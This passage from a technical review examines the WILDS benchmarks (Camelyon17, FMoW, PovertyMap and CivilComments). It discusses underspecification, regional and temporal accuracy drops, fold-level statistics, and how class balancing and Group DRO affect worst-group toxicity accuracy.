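| ID validation data | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) |

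With ID validation, the OOD spread is about 50 times the ID spread. All ten models perform almost equally well at the training hospitals but very differently at the new one, an example of underspecification.

The ID scores probably vary more between seeds because each run stops at the epoch with the best accuracy at the validation hospital, and that epoch can differ between runs. For example, two runs might both reach 98.7% accuracy at the training hospitals by the last epoch, but one might peak at the validation hospital after the first epoch, when its accuracy at the training hospitals is only 88%, while the other peaks at the end. Their ID scores would then be 88% and 98.7%, although they would have matched if both runs had continued to the end. This is an inference from the two rows of the table, because the developers did not publish scores by epoch.

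In the main text, the developers suggest that having several training domains and an OOD validation set may have reduced underspecification in WILDS. On Camelyon17, the OOD validation set brought the two spreads closer together, but it did so by raising the ID spread from 0.1 to 5.2 rather than lowering the OOD spread. In their appendix on the dataset, they conclude instead that some combinations of settings and seed do well at both familiar and new hospitals, but that the training and validation data don't reliably identify those combinations.

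The evidence that choosing models on the validation hospital helps at the test hospital is not strong. If the two sets of runs were independent, the 4.5-point gain would have a standard error of 2.5 points, which would make it 1.8 standard errors. Choosing models this way also lowered performance at the training hospitals by 5.5 points.

### A rerun from 2026

The ERM result also holds in a separate implementation. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) estimate quantities such as the share of tumour patches at a new hospital from a model's predictions and a small number of labels. They needed a model that had not been trained on the hospitals in question, so they followed the WILDS recipe for DenseNet-121. They trained for ten epochs with random flips of the images. They chose the model on ID validation data because their method assumes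 that no labels from a new hospital are available during training.

Their model was 96.6% accurate on the ID validation patches, 78.7% at the validation hospital and 67.3% at the test hospital. The test-hospital result is well within the range of the WILDS runs that used ID validation (65.8%, with a spread of 4.9). The ID score is about two points below the 98.7% in those runs, which had a spread of only 0.1, so the two recipes were not quite the same.

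This is only one run, but the score at the validation hospital is useful because neither new hospital influenced the choice of model. The model lost 17.9 points at the validation hospital and 29.3 at the test hospital, so the loss is large at both but depends heavily on which one serves as the test. In the original results, the loss at the validation hospital was 8.3 points (93.2 against 84.9), which is probably too small because the developers chose the models by their scores there.

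In the rerun, the model's mistakes were mostly missed tumours. Half the patches at the two new hospitals contain tumour, but the model's average predicted probability of tumour was 0.339. If its probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, it missed roughly 45% of the tumour patches and raised a false alarm on roughly 13% of the normal ones. The invented model that relied on darkness made the same kind of mistake at a hospital with a paler stain, but the average alone can't show that colour is the cause here.

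### Equal scores at familiar hospitals, different scores at the new one

The WILDS runs varied only the seed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many kinds of model on Camelyon17, including standard image networks and simpler classifiers built on random features. They trained all the models from scratch on data from the three training hospitals. Among models with an ID accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%.

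To measure how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, they fitted a straight line through all the models' scores, after rescaling the accuracies to stretch the ends of the range. The statistic $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. On FMoW, it was 0.98. On Camelyon17 it was much lower:

| Camelyon17 models trained from scratch | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| single runs | 0.40 |
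| averages of ten runs, trained to convergence | 0.39 |
| averages of ten runs, stopped on the validation hospital | 0.46 |
| averages of ten runs, stopped on ID validation data | 0.77 |

Averaging ten runs reduces the random variation between seeds by a factor of about three. If seeds caused most of the scatter, the averages should have been much closer to a line than the single runs, but $R^2$ stayed the same. Some kinds of model must therefore do consistently better at the new hospital than others with the same ID accuracy, although the WILDS results show that the seed also matters.

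Stopping on ID validation data made OOD accuracy much easier to predict. Miller and colleagues do not settle why. One possibility is that a model keeps changing in ways that matter at the new hospital after its ID accuracy has levelled off, and that stopping earlier prevents some of this change. However, ID validation gave the lower average score at the test hospital in the WILDS runs.

Two further experiments suggest that colour contributes a lot to the scatter. Randomly varying the colours of the training images raised $R^2$ for single runs to 0.77, while starting from networks pretrained on everyday photographs lowered it to 0.05.

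### Ten test slides are a small sample

Miller and colleagues suggest another cause. The test set has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide show the same piece of tissue with the same stain, so a model that misreads the stain may get thousands of them wrong at once.

They tested the idea with a simpler task, telling airplanes from cats in photos. They built test sets of 10,000 images by making many altered copies of a few originals. ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy poorly when there were only one or two originals per class, and much better when there were 100 or 500, with $R^2$ rising from 0.66 to 0.94. Repeating the training images in the same way did much less harm, and $R^2$ was 0.89 even with two originals per class in the training set. This supports the idea that too few independent test examples can produce scatter, but it doesn't prove that this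 happens on Camelyon17.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the scale. If $n$ patches come in groups of $m$, and the correlation between a model's errors on two patches from the same group is $\rho$, the patches are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. There are about 8,500 patches per test slide. With a correlation of only 0.05, which is an assumed value, the 85,054 patches would be worth about 200 independent ones. The standard error of an accuracy of 70% would then be 3.2 points, compared with 0.16 if all the patches were independent. This uncertainty is separate from the spread across seeds. Running more seeds shows more precisely how an algorithm does on these ten slides, but not how it would do on ten others from the same hospital.

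### Many classifiers on the same features

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, froze all of a published WILDS model except the final classifier and trained new classifiers on its features. Ordinary training gave almost the same result every time, 68.4% at the test hospital with a spread of 0.1. The large spread in the WILDS runs must therefore arise mainly while the network is learning its features.

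Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as the fraction of models in a class that fit the training and ID validation data well but make different predictions on OOD data. Their formal definition requires every pair of these models to disagree on almost every OOD example. When there are only two possible labels, at most two classifiers can do that, so the definition is more useful for explaining the idea than for calculating a value.

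To find such models, they trained about a dozen classifiers at once on the frozen features and added a penalty that pushes them to use different information. A linear classifier is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and the penalty for two classifiers is

$$\cos^2(w_1, w_2) = \frac{(w_1 \cdot w_2)^2}{\lVert w_1\rVert^2\,\lVert w_2\rVert^2}$$

It is 1 if the two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two classifiers whose weights differ only in combinations of features that never change in real images would give the same answers, so Teney and colleagues compared only the parts of the weights that lie along directions in which the features of real images vary.

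| Classifier on the same frozen features | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 84.9 (0.1) | 68.4 (0.1) |
| best classifier, with the penalty | 85.3 (0.5) | 74.6 (0.9) |
| best classifier, with the penalty limited to realistic directions | 88.4 (0.7) | 81.6 (1.4) |
| the same, after fine-tuning and combining classifiers | 88.4 (0.7) | 82.5 (2.4) |

Some classifiers did much better than ordinary training and others did worse, and their accuracy at the training hospitals did not predict their accuracy at the other two. The frozen network had therefore already learned features that were useful at the test hospital, which the ordinary classifier did not use well. The best classifier's accuracy also depended heavily on which published network supplied the features.

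Teney and colleagues used the labels of the test patches to pick the best classifier, so their 82.5% is not comparable with the 70.3% in the WILDS table. The best classifier for the validation hospital was usually a different one, so the two columns do not describe a single model. Someone without labels from the new hospital could not have reliably identified the good classifiers.

A few labels might be enough to choose a classifier. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test patches, fewer than 1,000, and found that accuracy on this sample had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the rest. But patches from the same slide are alike, so accuracy on a sample from the ten test slides would naturally track accuracy on the other patches from those slides. The experiment did not test whether labelled patches from a few of a hospital's slides can show which classifier will work best on its future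 slides.

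## FMoW and PovertyMap: satellite images from later years and other countries

The two satellite datasets, FMoW and PovertyMap, combine domain generalization with subpopulation shift. FMoW tests models on later years and scores them on the worst of five regions. PovertyMap tests them on unseen African countries and scores them on the worse of urban and rural areas. On both datasets, the performance of models trained with standard methods drops slightly on average but sharply in one group.

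### Land use before 2013 and after 2016

The FMoW images come from a collection of more than a million satellite photos from over 200 countries, dating from 2002 to 2018. The 62 labels include shopping mall, road bridge and educational institution. WILDS has 76,863 training images from before 2013, 19,915 validation images from 2013 to 2015 and 22,108 test images from 2016 onwards. No place in the training set appears in the validation or test sets, so a model can't do well by memorising places.

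The developers used three random seeds to fine-tune a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs. The table gives its accuracy by region on held-out images from the training years and on the later test images. The image counts come from *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025).

| Region | Training images | Test images | Accuracy, training years | Accuracy, 2016 onwards | Change |
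|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34,816 | 5,858 | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Americas | 20,973 | 8,024 | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 17,809 | 4,963 | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Oceania | 1,641 | 666 | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| Africa | 1,582 | 2,593 | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| All images | 76,863 | 22,108 | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |

Neither the change in year nor the change in region lowers accuracy much alone. On images from the training years, the model is more accurate for Africa than for Europe, even though it trained on 22 times as many European images as African ones. On later images from Europe, Asia and the Americas, its accuracy is three to six points lower than on earlier ones. Accuracy falls sharply only on later images from Africa.

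The African score for the training years is probably based on few images. If Africa makes up 2% of that test set, as it does of the training set, it has about 230 images there, and the score is uncertain by about three points, which is far too little to explain a 37-point drop.

Most of this doesn't show in the average because only 12% of the test images are from Africa. If every region had kept its accuracy from the training years, the average on the test images would have been 61.2%, which is 8.2 points higher than it was. African images account for 4.3 of those points.

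The worst-region score falls from 58.3 to 32.3, a gap of 26.0 points, but the two scores come from different regions. The worst region is usually Europe, which has the most training images, on the training years and Africa on the later years. The model's score within Africa therefore falls by more than the official gap. Miller and colleagues also found that Africa was generally the worst region for the many kinds of model they tested.

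### Adding later images to the training set

The results above come from a train-to-train comparison. For the mixed-to-test comparison, the developers replaced half of the training images with an equal number of images from 2013 to 2018 that are not in the test set.

| Accuracy on the test images from 2016 onwards | Trained on images before 2013 | Half the training images from 2013 to 2018 | Gap |
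|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 53.0 | 57.4 | 4.4 |
| Last year only (2017) | 48.1 | 54.3 | 6.2 |
| Worst region | 32.3 | 48.6 | 16.3 |

The fairer comparison shrinks the worst-region gap from 26.0 to 16.3 points because even a model trained with recent images reaches only 48.6 in its worst region, 9.7 points below the original model's 58.3 on the earlier years. Under this comparison, those 9.7 points count as the effect of harder test images, but some of the loss may come from the shift, since the mixed model may still have too few recent African images. On the old images, the mixed model's average accuracy was 59.0, slightly below the original model's 59.7.

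The remaining 16.3 points may not be due to time alone. Africa's share of the images rises from 2% in the training set to 4% in the validation set and 12% in the test set. If the later images that the developers added for the mixed model also had a larger share from Africa, the comparison can't separate the effect of training on more recent images from that of training on more African ones.

Koh and colleagues conclude that a large difference between regions appears only when the time shift is also present. The mixed model's results partly support this. Its worst region is still 8.8 points below its average, but the original model's is 20.7 points below.

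### What changed in Africa?

The small number of African training images cannot be the whole explanation, because Oceania has almost as few and remains the model's best region. Koh and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both call Oceania the smallest region, but by the counts in the table, Africa is slightly smaller. Koh and colleagues suspect that buildings and roads in Oceania look more like those in data-rich regions, while Africa is more distinct and may have changed more between 2002 and 2018. They also write that accuracy in Oceania did not drop, but it fell by almost 11 points from a high starting level.

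The developers suggest that a difference in class proportions partly caused the drop. Africa has far fewer recreational facilities and many more single residential units than other regions, and a model that has learned which labels are common elsewhere will tend to guess those. However, the same model scored 69.1 on earlier African images, so a constant difference can't explain the drop. The mix of classes within Africa would have to have changed over time. The developers found no comparably large change in the dataset as a whole between the periods before and after 2013, but Africa contributes so few of the early images that a change within it would barely show in the total.

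The developers also considered whether new cameras had caused the decline in accuracy, since the WorldView-3 satellite began taking images in 2014, after the training period. They looked for the cause elsewhere because accuracy declined gradually, and a new sensor should produce a sudden drop.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of shifts over time, also reports a gradual decline on FMoW. Models given standard training on images up to 2015 scored 58.1 on held-out images from those years and 54.1 on images from 2016 and 2017, with better results on years closer to the training period. Slow change in what buildings and land look like would fit this pattern, but the average loss is only four points, and slow worldwide change doesn't explain why Africa lost about ten times as much as Europe or Asia.

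The later photos may also come from other African countries, or other kinds of place, than the earlier ones, since the test set has more African images than the whole eleven-year training set. The region label would hide such a change, and the model would face new places as well as a new period. *OT on the Map* (2026), which measures how much satellite images differ between places, treats continents as too coarse for a similar reason, and instead uses the 25 countries or regions with the most training images as its domains. Breaking down the African scores by country and year would directly test whether a change of places affects the results.

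### Years or regions as domains?

The WILDS developers used years as the domains for CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. These methods' worst-region scores were 0.6 to 2.3 points below ERM's 32.3. The differences are too small to rank the methods, since the spread over three seeds was about 1.3 points. But ERM was ahead in each of the five regions, and its average accuracy was 53.0, compared with 50.5 for CORAL, 50.8 for IRM and 52.1 for Group DRO. A 2023 rerun in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* gave similar results, with ERM at 32.4 and no gain from existing methods for group shifts.

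Years are the natural domains if the aim is to cope with later images, but the evidence that using them helps even with the time shift is poor. In WILDS, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all lowered the average accuracy, which mostly reflects the change of period. In the *Wild-Time* experiments, where the domains were overlapping windows of several years, CORAL scored 49.4, IRM 45.0 and Group DRO 43.9, against ERM's 54.1. Training on the years in order, which favours the most recent images, gave 44.3. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), which proposes a newer method, still trains with eleven years as domains.

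Years also do nothing to direct an algorithm towards Africa, because the African images are a small part of every year.

The training data give little reason to expect much from using regions as the groups. Africa had one of the two highest accuracies of any region on the training years. If the training losses rank the regions the same way, Group DRO would concentrate on Europe or Asia. Sampling every region equally would raise Africa from 2% to 20% of the training examples, but only by repeating the same 1,582 old images more often.

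Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues ran this experiment with a ResNet-50, another standard image network, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). Worst-region accuracy was 31.4 for ERM and 31.2 with equal sampling of the regions. Group DRO scored 30.2, or 33.1 when they stopped training at the point with the best worst-region accuracy on the validation images. Crasto and Rolf used the regions as domains with a much larger pretrained model. Their three algorithms gained 0.8 to 2.4 points over ERM in the worst region but lost about two points in average accuracy. The standard errors were around one point, so those gains are also uncertain.

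*Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the region labels to train a separate final classifier for each region on top of shared features, rather than to make the model treat all regions alike. For a test image, the method averages the classifiers' predictions and gives more weight to regions related to the image's own, based on geography and on relations that the model learns. It scored 39.5 in the worst region, compared with 34.9 for ERM and 36.5 for CORAL in the same experiments, where every method received the region information as an extra input. The method requires knowing where a test image comes from, which is easy for satellite images.

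The largest gain in these experiments came from recent labels. Izmailov and colleagues kept the features of their ERM model and retrained only the final layer on validation images from 2013 to 2015, using the same number from each region. Oceania has only 693 validation images, so each balanced set had at most 3,465. Worst-region accuracy rose from 31.4% to 41.6%. Retraining the final layer of the Group DRO models gave similar results (40.3% and 42.5%), so Group DRO had not produced clearly better features.

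Retraining on these images changes both the balance between regions and the years the training images come from. The newer images are the likelier source of the gain, because balance alone had not helped during ordinary training, though retraining one layer differs from training a whole network. The retraining also uses validation labels, which the standard WILDS rules don't allow for training. Still, the result fits the mixed-to-test comparison. The model had already learned much of what it needed for later African images, but nothing in the data from before 2013 showed which of its features would keep working.

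### Wealth in unseen countries

PovertyMap covers 19,669 places in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. A model has to use a satellite image of a place to predict how wealthy it is, so that governments and aid organisations can estimate poverty where surveys are missing. In most African countries, at least four years pass between nationally representative surveys.

The target is an index of household assets. It condenses survey answers about what households own into one number, their first principal component. Each image has seven channels from a Landsat satellite and an eighth for the brightness of lights at night. At 30 metres per pixel, the image is about 6.7 kilometres wide.

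Models are compared by the Pearson correlation between the predicted wealth $\hat y$ and the surveyed wealth $y$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the predictions increase exactly linearly with the true values, and 0 if there is no linear relation. A model that overestimates every place by the same amount still gets a 1. But each test set pools several countries, so errors that differ between countries lower the score.

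A model can reach a high overall correlation largely by telling towns from villages, because towns are richer in all 23 countries. Suppose there are equally many towns and villages, with an average wealth index of 0.5 in towns and −0.5 in villages, and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. A model that knows only whether a place is a town would have a correlation of 0.71, although it could not identify the poorer of two villages. The developers therefore score urban and rural places separately. The rural correlation is usually the lower one, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that poverty is also more common in rural areas.

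For each of five ways of dividing the countries, called folds, the developers trained a ResNet-18, a small neural network, on 13 or 14 countries and tested it on four or five others. For a mixed-to-test comparison, they also trained on the same number of images drawn from all 23 countries.

| Correlation | Familiar countries | New countries | New countries, with some of their images in training |
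|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Urban places | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Rural places | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Lower of urban and rural | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

On PovertyMap, the overall correlation falls by 0.04 in countries not seen in training, and the lower of the urban and rural correlations falls by 0.12. The fairer comparison widens the second gap to 0.15, whereas it narrowed the gap on FMoW. A model trained with some data from the test countries does as well there as elsewhere, so those countries are not inherently harder.

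Part of that advantage may come from overlapping images. The developers split the images from familiar countries at random, so images of two nearby villages can overlap even when one is in the training set and the other is in the test set. The mixed training set probably has the same overlap. Earlier work on the same data avoided it and found a much smaller loss in new countries. Koh and colleagues consider the overlap reasonable, since anyone with more labelled data from a country would also have more labels for nearby villages.

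The rural result is not a case of a neglected minority. About two thirds of the training images in one standard fold are rural, according to Crasto and Rolf's counts. More likely reasons lie in the images and labels:

- Lights at night say little about differences between villages that have almost none. They still help, since removing the channel lowered the rural correlation in new countries by 0.06 and the overall one by 0.04.
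- The survey organisation shifts the published coordinates to protect privacy, by up to 2 kilometres for towns and up to 10 for villages. Most images still contain the right place, according to the developers, but some villages may lie outside their own image.
- The same sight can mean different things in different countries. Koh and colleagues give the example of metal roofs, which indicate wealthier households in Kenya and Uganda but might not do so elsewhere. The health of crops depends on climate and on what farmers grow, as well as on wealth.

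Uninformative nighttime lights and shifted survey coordinates also affect predictions in the training countries, so they help explain why rural scores are low everywhere. Only signs of wealth whose meaning differs between countries directly explain why scores drop in new countries.

### What the spread between folds means

With countries as domains, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO scored between 0.39 and 0.44, compared with 0.45 for ERM. The standard deviations are 0.06 or 0.07, so the four methods seem indistinguishable.

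As noted earlier, though, this spread mostly reflects differences between folds. If a fold is hard for every method, it lowers all their scores together and barely changes the differences between them. The standard error of a difference, as calculated for Camelyon17, therefore needs an extra term, and $n$ is now the number of folds:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2}{n}}$$

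Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across folds. For ERM and Group DRO, the standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both 0.06 and $n$ is 5. If $\rho$ were 0, the standard error would be 0.038, and Group DRO's deficit of 0.06 would be 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If $\rho$ were, for example, 0.8, the standard error would be 0.017 and the deficit 3.5 standard errors, which would be significant even with five folds. Because $\rho$ can't be calculated from the averages, the comparison should use the scores from each fold. CORAL's deficit of 0.01 would be negligible in either case.

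Vadlamani and colleagues trained a model on one of the five PovertyMap folds and tested it on ten countries together, including Ethiopia, Mali and Tanzania. The overall correlation was 0.868 on held-out places in the training countries and 0.830 in the ten new ones. Both are about 0.05 above the WILDS averages, but the gap between them is the same, 0.04.

The algorithms still scored below ERM when the domains were urban and rural areas instead of countries. In Crasto and Rolf's experiments on the same five folds, IRM and Group DRO scored 0.41 and CORAL 0.39, against 0.45 for ERM. Crasto and Rolf got much better results by giving the model the coordinates of each place. A separate network, pretrained on photos with known locations, turns the latitude and longitude into features, which rescale and shift the features of the satellite image. This raised the lower of the urban and rural correlations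 to 0.57, close to the 0.60 of the mixed-to-test run, and the overall correlation from 0.78 to 0.82.

Coordinates can help in a country without training data because nearby places tend to have similar wealth, and a village there may have labelled neighbours across the border. The gain should therefore be smaller for a country far from any surveyed one.

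## CivilComments: toxicity labels for comments that mention demographic groups

CivilComments is the only WILDS dataset on which CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all beat standard training (ERM). Their worst-group accuracies range from 65.6% to 70.0%, compared with 56.0% for ERM. Most of that gain does not require a specialised algorithm, since training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using any identity information, reaches 69.2%.

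### The comments and the 16 groups

The comments come from Civil Comments, a platform for commenting on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment for toxicity, and the majority vote determined its label. The WILDS developers split the articles at random, which gave 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. The training and test comments therefore come from the same distribution, unlike the training and test satellite images.

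The identity labels record which groups a comment mentions, not who wrote it. Earlier toxicity classifiers learned to link mentions of some groups with toxicity, so they flagged harmless comments about those groups. To get enough test data, the developers merged some of the original labels. "Other religions", for example, includes Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist. Even so, the smallest of the 16 groups, toxic comments that mention other religions, has only 520 test comments. About 60% of the training comments mention none of the eight identities, so they belong to no group.

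Splitting each identity's comments by label shows which kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose 100 comments mention identity A and 100 mention identity B, with 20 toxic comments in each set. The model catches all the toxic comments that mention A but also flags 10 non-toxic ones. For B, it flags no non-toxic comments but misses 10 toxic ones. Its accuracy is 90% for both identities. After the split, its accuracy for A is 87.5% on non-toxic comments and 100% on toxic ones, while for B it is 100% on non-toxic comments and 50% on toxic ones. The worst-group score is therefore 50%.

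### How much comes from balanced sampling?

The developers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, with five random seeds per method. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO were designed for groups that do not overlap. The 16 groups do overlap, so the developers trained these methods with two groups (toxic and non-toxic) or four (each label, with and without a mention of Black people).

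| Training method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Balanced sampling | label | 89.8 (0.4) | 69.2 (0.9) |
| Group DRO | label | 90.2 (0.3) | 69.1 (1.8) |
| Balanced sampling | label × Black | 89.2 (0.6) | 66.2 (1.2) |
| CORAL | label × Black | 88.7 (0.5) | 65.6 (1.3) |
| IRM | label × Black | 88.8 (0.7) | 66.3 (2.1) |
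| Group DRO | label × Black | 89.9 (0.5) | 70.0 (2.0) |

ERM's average accuracy of 92.2% is only about 3 points higher than a model would get by never flagging a comment, because about 89% of comments are non-toxic. ERM was less accurate on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones. For example, it flagged only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions.

The gains of CORAL and IRM came from their balanced sampling. CORAL scored 0.6 points lower than balanced sampling alone over the same four groups, and IRM scored 0.1 points higher. Group DRO's lead over plain class balancing is 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.0, so it could easily be chance. A Group DRO run with 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, did about as well as the other Group DRO runs.

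Adding the Black identity to balanced sampling lowered the test score by 3.0 points, about 4.5 standard errors. But it raised the validation score by 0.7 points, so the drop may be specific to the test comments.

### Balancing the classes moves the decision threshold

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, counted 238,523 non-toxic and 30,515 toxic training comments, a ratio of 7.8 to 1. Balanced sampling therefore gives each toxic comment 7.8 times its usual weight relative to a non-toxic one. If $p$ is the probability that a comment is toxic in the original data, a model that learns the balanced data perfectly will predict a probability $p'$ with

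$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 7.8 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The model flags a comment when $p'$ is above 50%, which happens when $p$ is above $1/(1+7.8)$, or about 11%. Balancing the classes thus has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% to 11%:

| Probability of being toxic, original data | Probability after balancing | Flagged by ERM? | Flagged after balancing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | no | no |
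| 20% | 66% | no | yes |
| 60% | 92% | yes | yes |

The balanced model catches more toxic comments and also flags more harmless ones. ERM did poorly on toxic comments, so worst-group accuracy rises, but average accuracy falls because most comments are harmless. A real network learns these probabilities only roughly, so the equivalence is approximate.

Another option is to move the threshold without retraining. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) multiplied a trained model's score for each class by a constant chosen on validation data with group labels. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, this raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8%, compared with 88.4% for Group DRO. Rescaling therefore gave an ordinary model much of Group DRO's advantage on that dataset.

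### The groups trade off against each other

Koh and colleagues published accuracies by group for the Group DRO model that used only the toxic and non-toxic labels. The table also shows the share of each identity's test comments that are toxic and the share of the model's flags that are correct, both calculated from those accuracies and the group sizes.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share of comments | Accuracy, non-toxic | Accuracy, toxic | Correct flags |
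|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2 | 79.6 | 57% |
| White | 28% | 73.4 | 78.8 | 54% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0 | 73.7 | 54% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7 | 72.1 | 53% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4 | 75.1 | 54% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4 | 72.0 | 50% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0 | 73.7 | 54% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6 | 69.2 | 49% |

The model wrongly flags a larger share of harmless comments about an identity when comments about that identity are more often toxic. It flags 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. This is consistent with the model treating the mention of an identity as evidence of toxicity, although the comments may also differ in other ways.

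The model is least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christians (69.2%) and harmless comments that mention Black people (72.2%). A lower toxicity threshold would catch more of the toxic comments but also flag more of the harmless ones, so moving one threshold for everyone could not raise worst-group accuracy by as much as three points. When the developers tried to improve accuracy on comments that mention Black people, it rose slightly on those groups but fell on others, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

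Other models fail mainly by labeling non-toxic comments as toxic. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), one trained model correctly classified only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 60.1% of those that mention Muslims.

Class balancing alone does not remove the link between identity mentions and toxicity. Idrissi and colleagues found that 16.4% of the training comments that mention any of the eight identities are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. After class balancing, the shares are 61% and 40%, so a model that used only the presence of an identity mention would now label every comment with one as toxic. Balancing all four combinations of label and identity mention makes both shares 50%, so the mention alone no longer predicts toxicity.

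### Better-tuned comparisons

To test whether this extra balancing helps, Idrissi and colleagues gave each method 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times, using BERT. These are the worst-group accuracies on CivilComments:

| Method | Identity labels in training? | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 61.3 (2.0) |
| Class reweighting | no | 67.5 (0.6) |
| Class subsampling | no | 51.2 (3.0) |
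| Just Train Twice | no | 67.8 (1.6) |
| Group reweighting | yes | 72.0 (1.9) |
| Group subsampling | yes | 71.8 (1.4) |
| Group DRO | yes | 69.9 (1.2) |

Reweighting means sampling classes or groups equally often, and subsampling means discarding data until the classes or groups are the same size. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with the examples the first misclassified appearing more often.

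Group reweighting scored 4.5 points above class reweighting, a gap of about five standard errors. Identity labels therefore helped in training here, though they gave almost no benefit in the WILDS runs. The difference may come from how the groups were defined, since the WILDS runs grouped comments by whether they mentioned Black people, while Idrissi and colleagues pooled all eight identities. Group DRO's adaptive weights again gave no improvement over simple balancing. Tuning also raised ERM about five points above its WILDS result, although with a different model.

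Class subsampling was the only balancing method that did worse than ERM. It discards seven out of eight non-toxic comments, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that it can drop nearly all examples of a small group by chance. The loss of data doesn't fully explain the low score, because subsampling to four equal groups scored 20 points higher, even though it would leave only about 51,000 comments, compared with 61,000 for class subsampling.

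Full class balancing did not help in a larger benchmark. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including a smaller version of CivilComments with 148,304 training comments. In the hardest setting, where no identity labels were available even for choosing the model, ERM scored 63.2, class resampling 61.0, class reweighting 59.3, and Group DRO with the two classes as its groups 61.5. The highest score, 68.6, came from a milder reweighting based on the square root of the class sizes. For a ratio of 7.8 to 1, that would give toxic comments 2.8 times their usual weight and move the threshold to about 26%, compared with 11% under full balancing. Full balancing may therefore make harmless comments the worst group, although Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. ERM's score was also fairly high to begin with, probably because every model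 was selected by its accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

The rule for deciding when to stop training can matter as much as the training method. Yang and colleagues compared several such rules with an ideal rule based on worst-group accuracy on the test data. On CivilComments, stopping at the best overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 13.7 points relative to the ideal rule, about as much as class balancing raised it in the WILDS runs. Stopping at the best accuracy on the worse class lowered it by 3.2 points and needed no identity labels. The WILDS developers chose their models by worst-group validation accuracy, so even their class-balanced model used identity labels indirectly.

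Class balancing can also lose its benefit if training goes on too long. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained BERT without early stopping, and worst-group accuracy collapsed when they oversampled toxic comments or gave them more weight. They attribute this to overfitting on a small set of comments that the model sees repeatedly. They instead discarded non-toxic comments until the ratio was 3 to 1, then sampled the two classes equally often. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, and selecting by the accuracy of the worse class led to the same choice.

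They also compared five sizes of BERT. Larger models did better on the worst group only with a suitable form of class balancing. Without it, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew, and the largest declines were on CivilComments. The experiments don't show how current language models, which are far larger, would do.

### Two ways of scoring the same dataset

The 77.6 is not comparable with the WILDS scores because LaBonte and colleagues merged the eight identities into one yes-or-no attribute. This gives four non-overlapping groups instead of the 16 overlapping groups in WILDS. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes an experiment with the same four groups, while *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses the 16 WILDS groups.

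Merging the groups hides differences between identities. Pooling the eight identities in the table above gives an accuracy of about 86% on harmless comments and 75% on toxic ones (counting a comment once for each identity it mentions), but accuracy on harmless comments that mention Black people is 72.2%. The two versions also share a name and the same training and test split, so their scores are easy to confuse. LaBonte and colleagues list Idrissi and colleagues among the users of the four-group version, although Idrissi and colleagues mention it only for training Group DRO.

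### Retraining only the last layer

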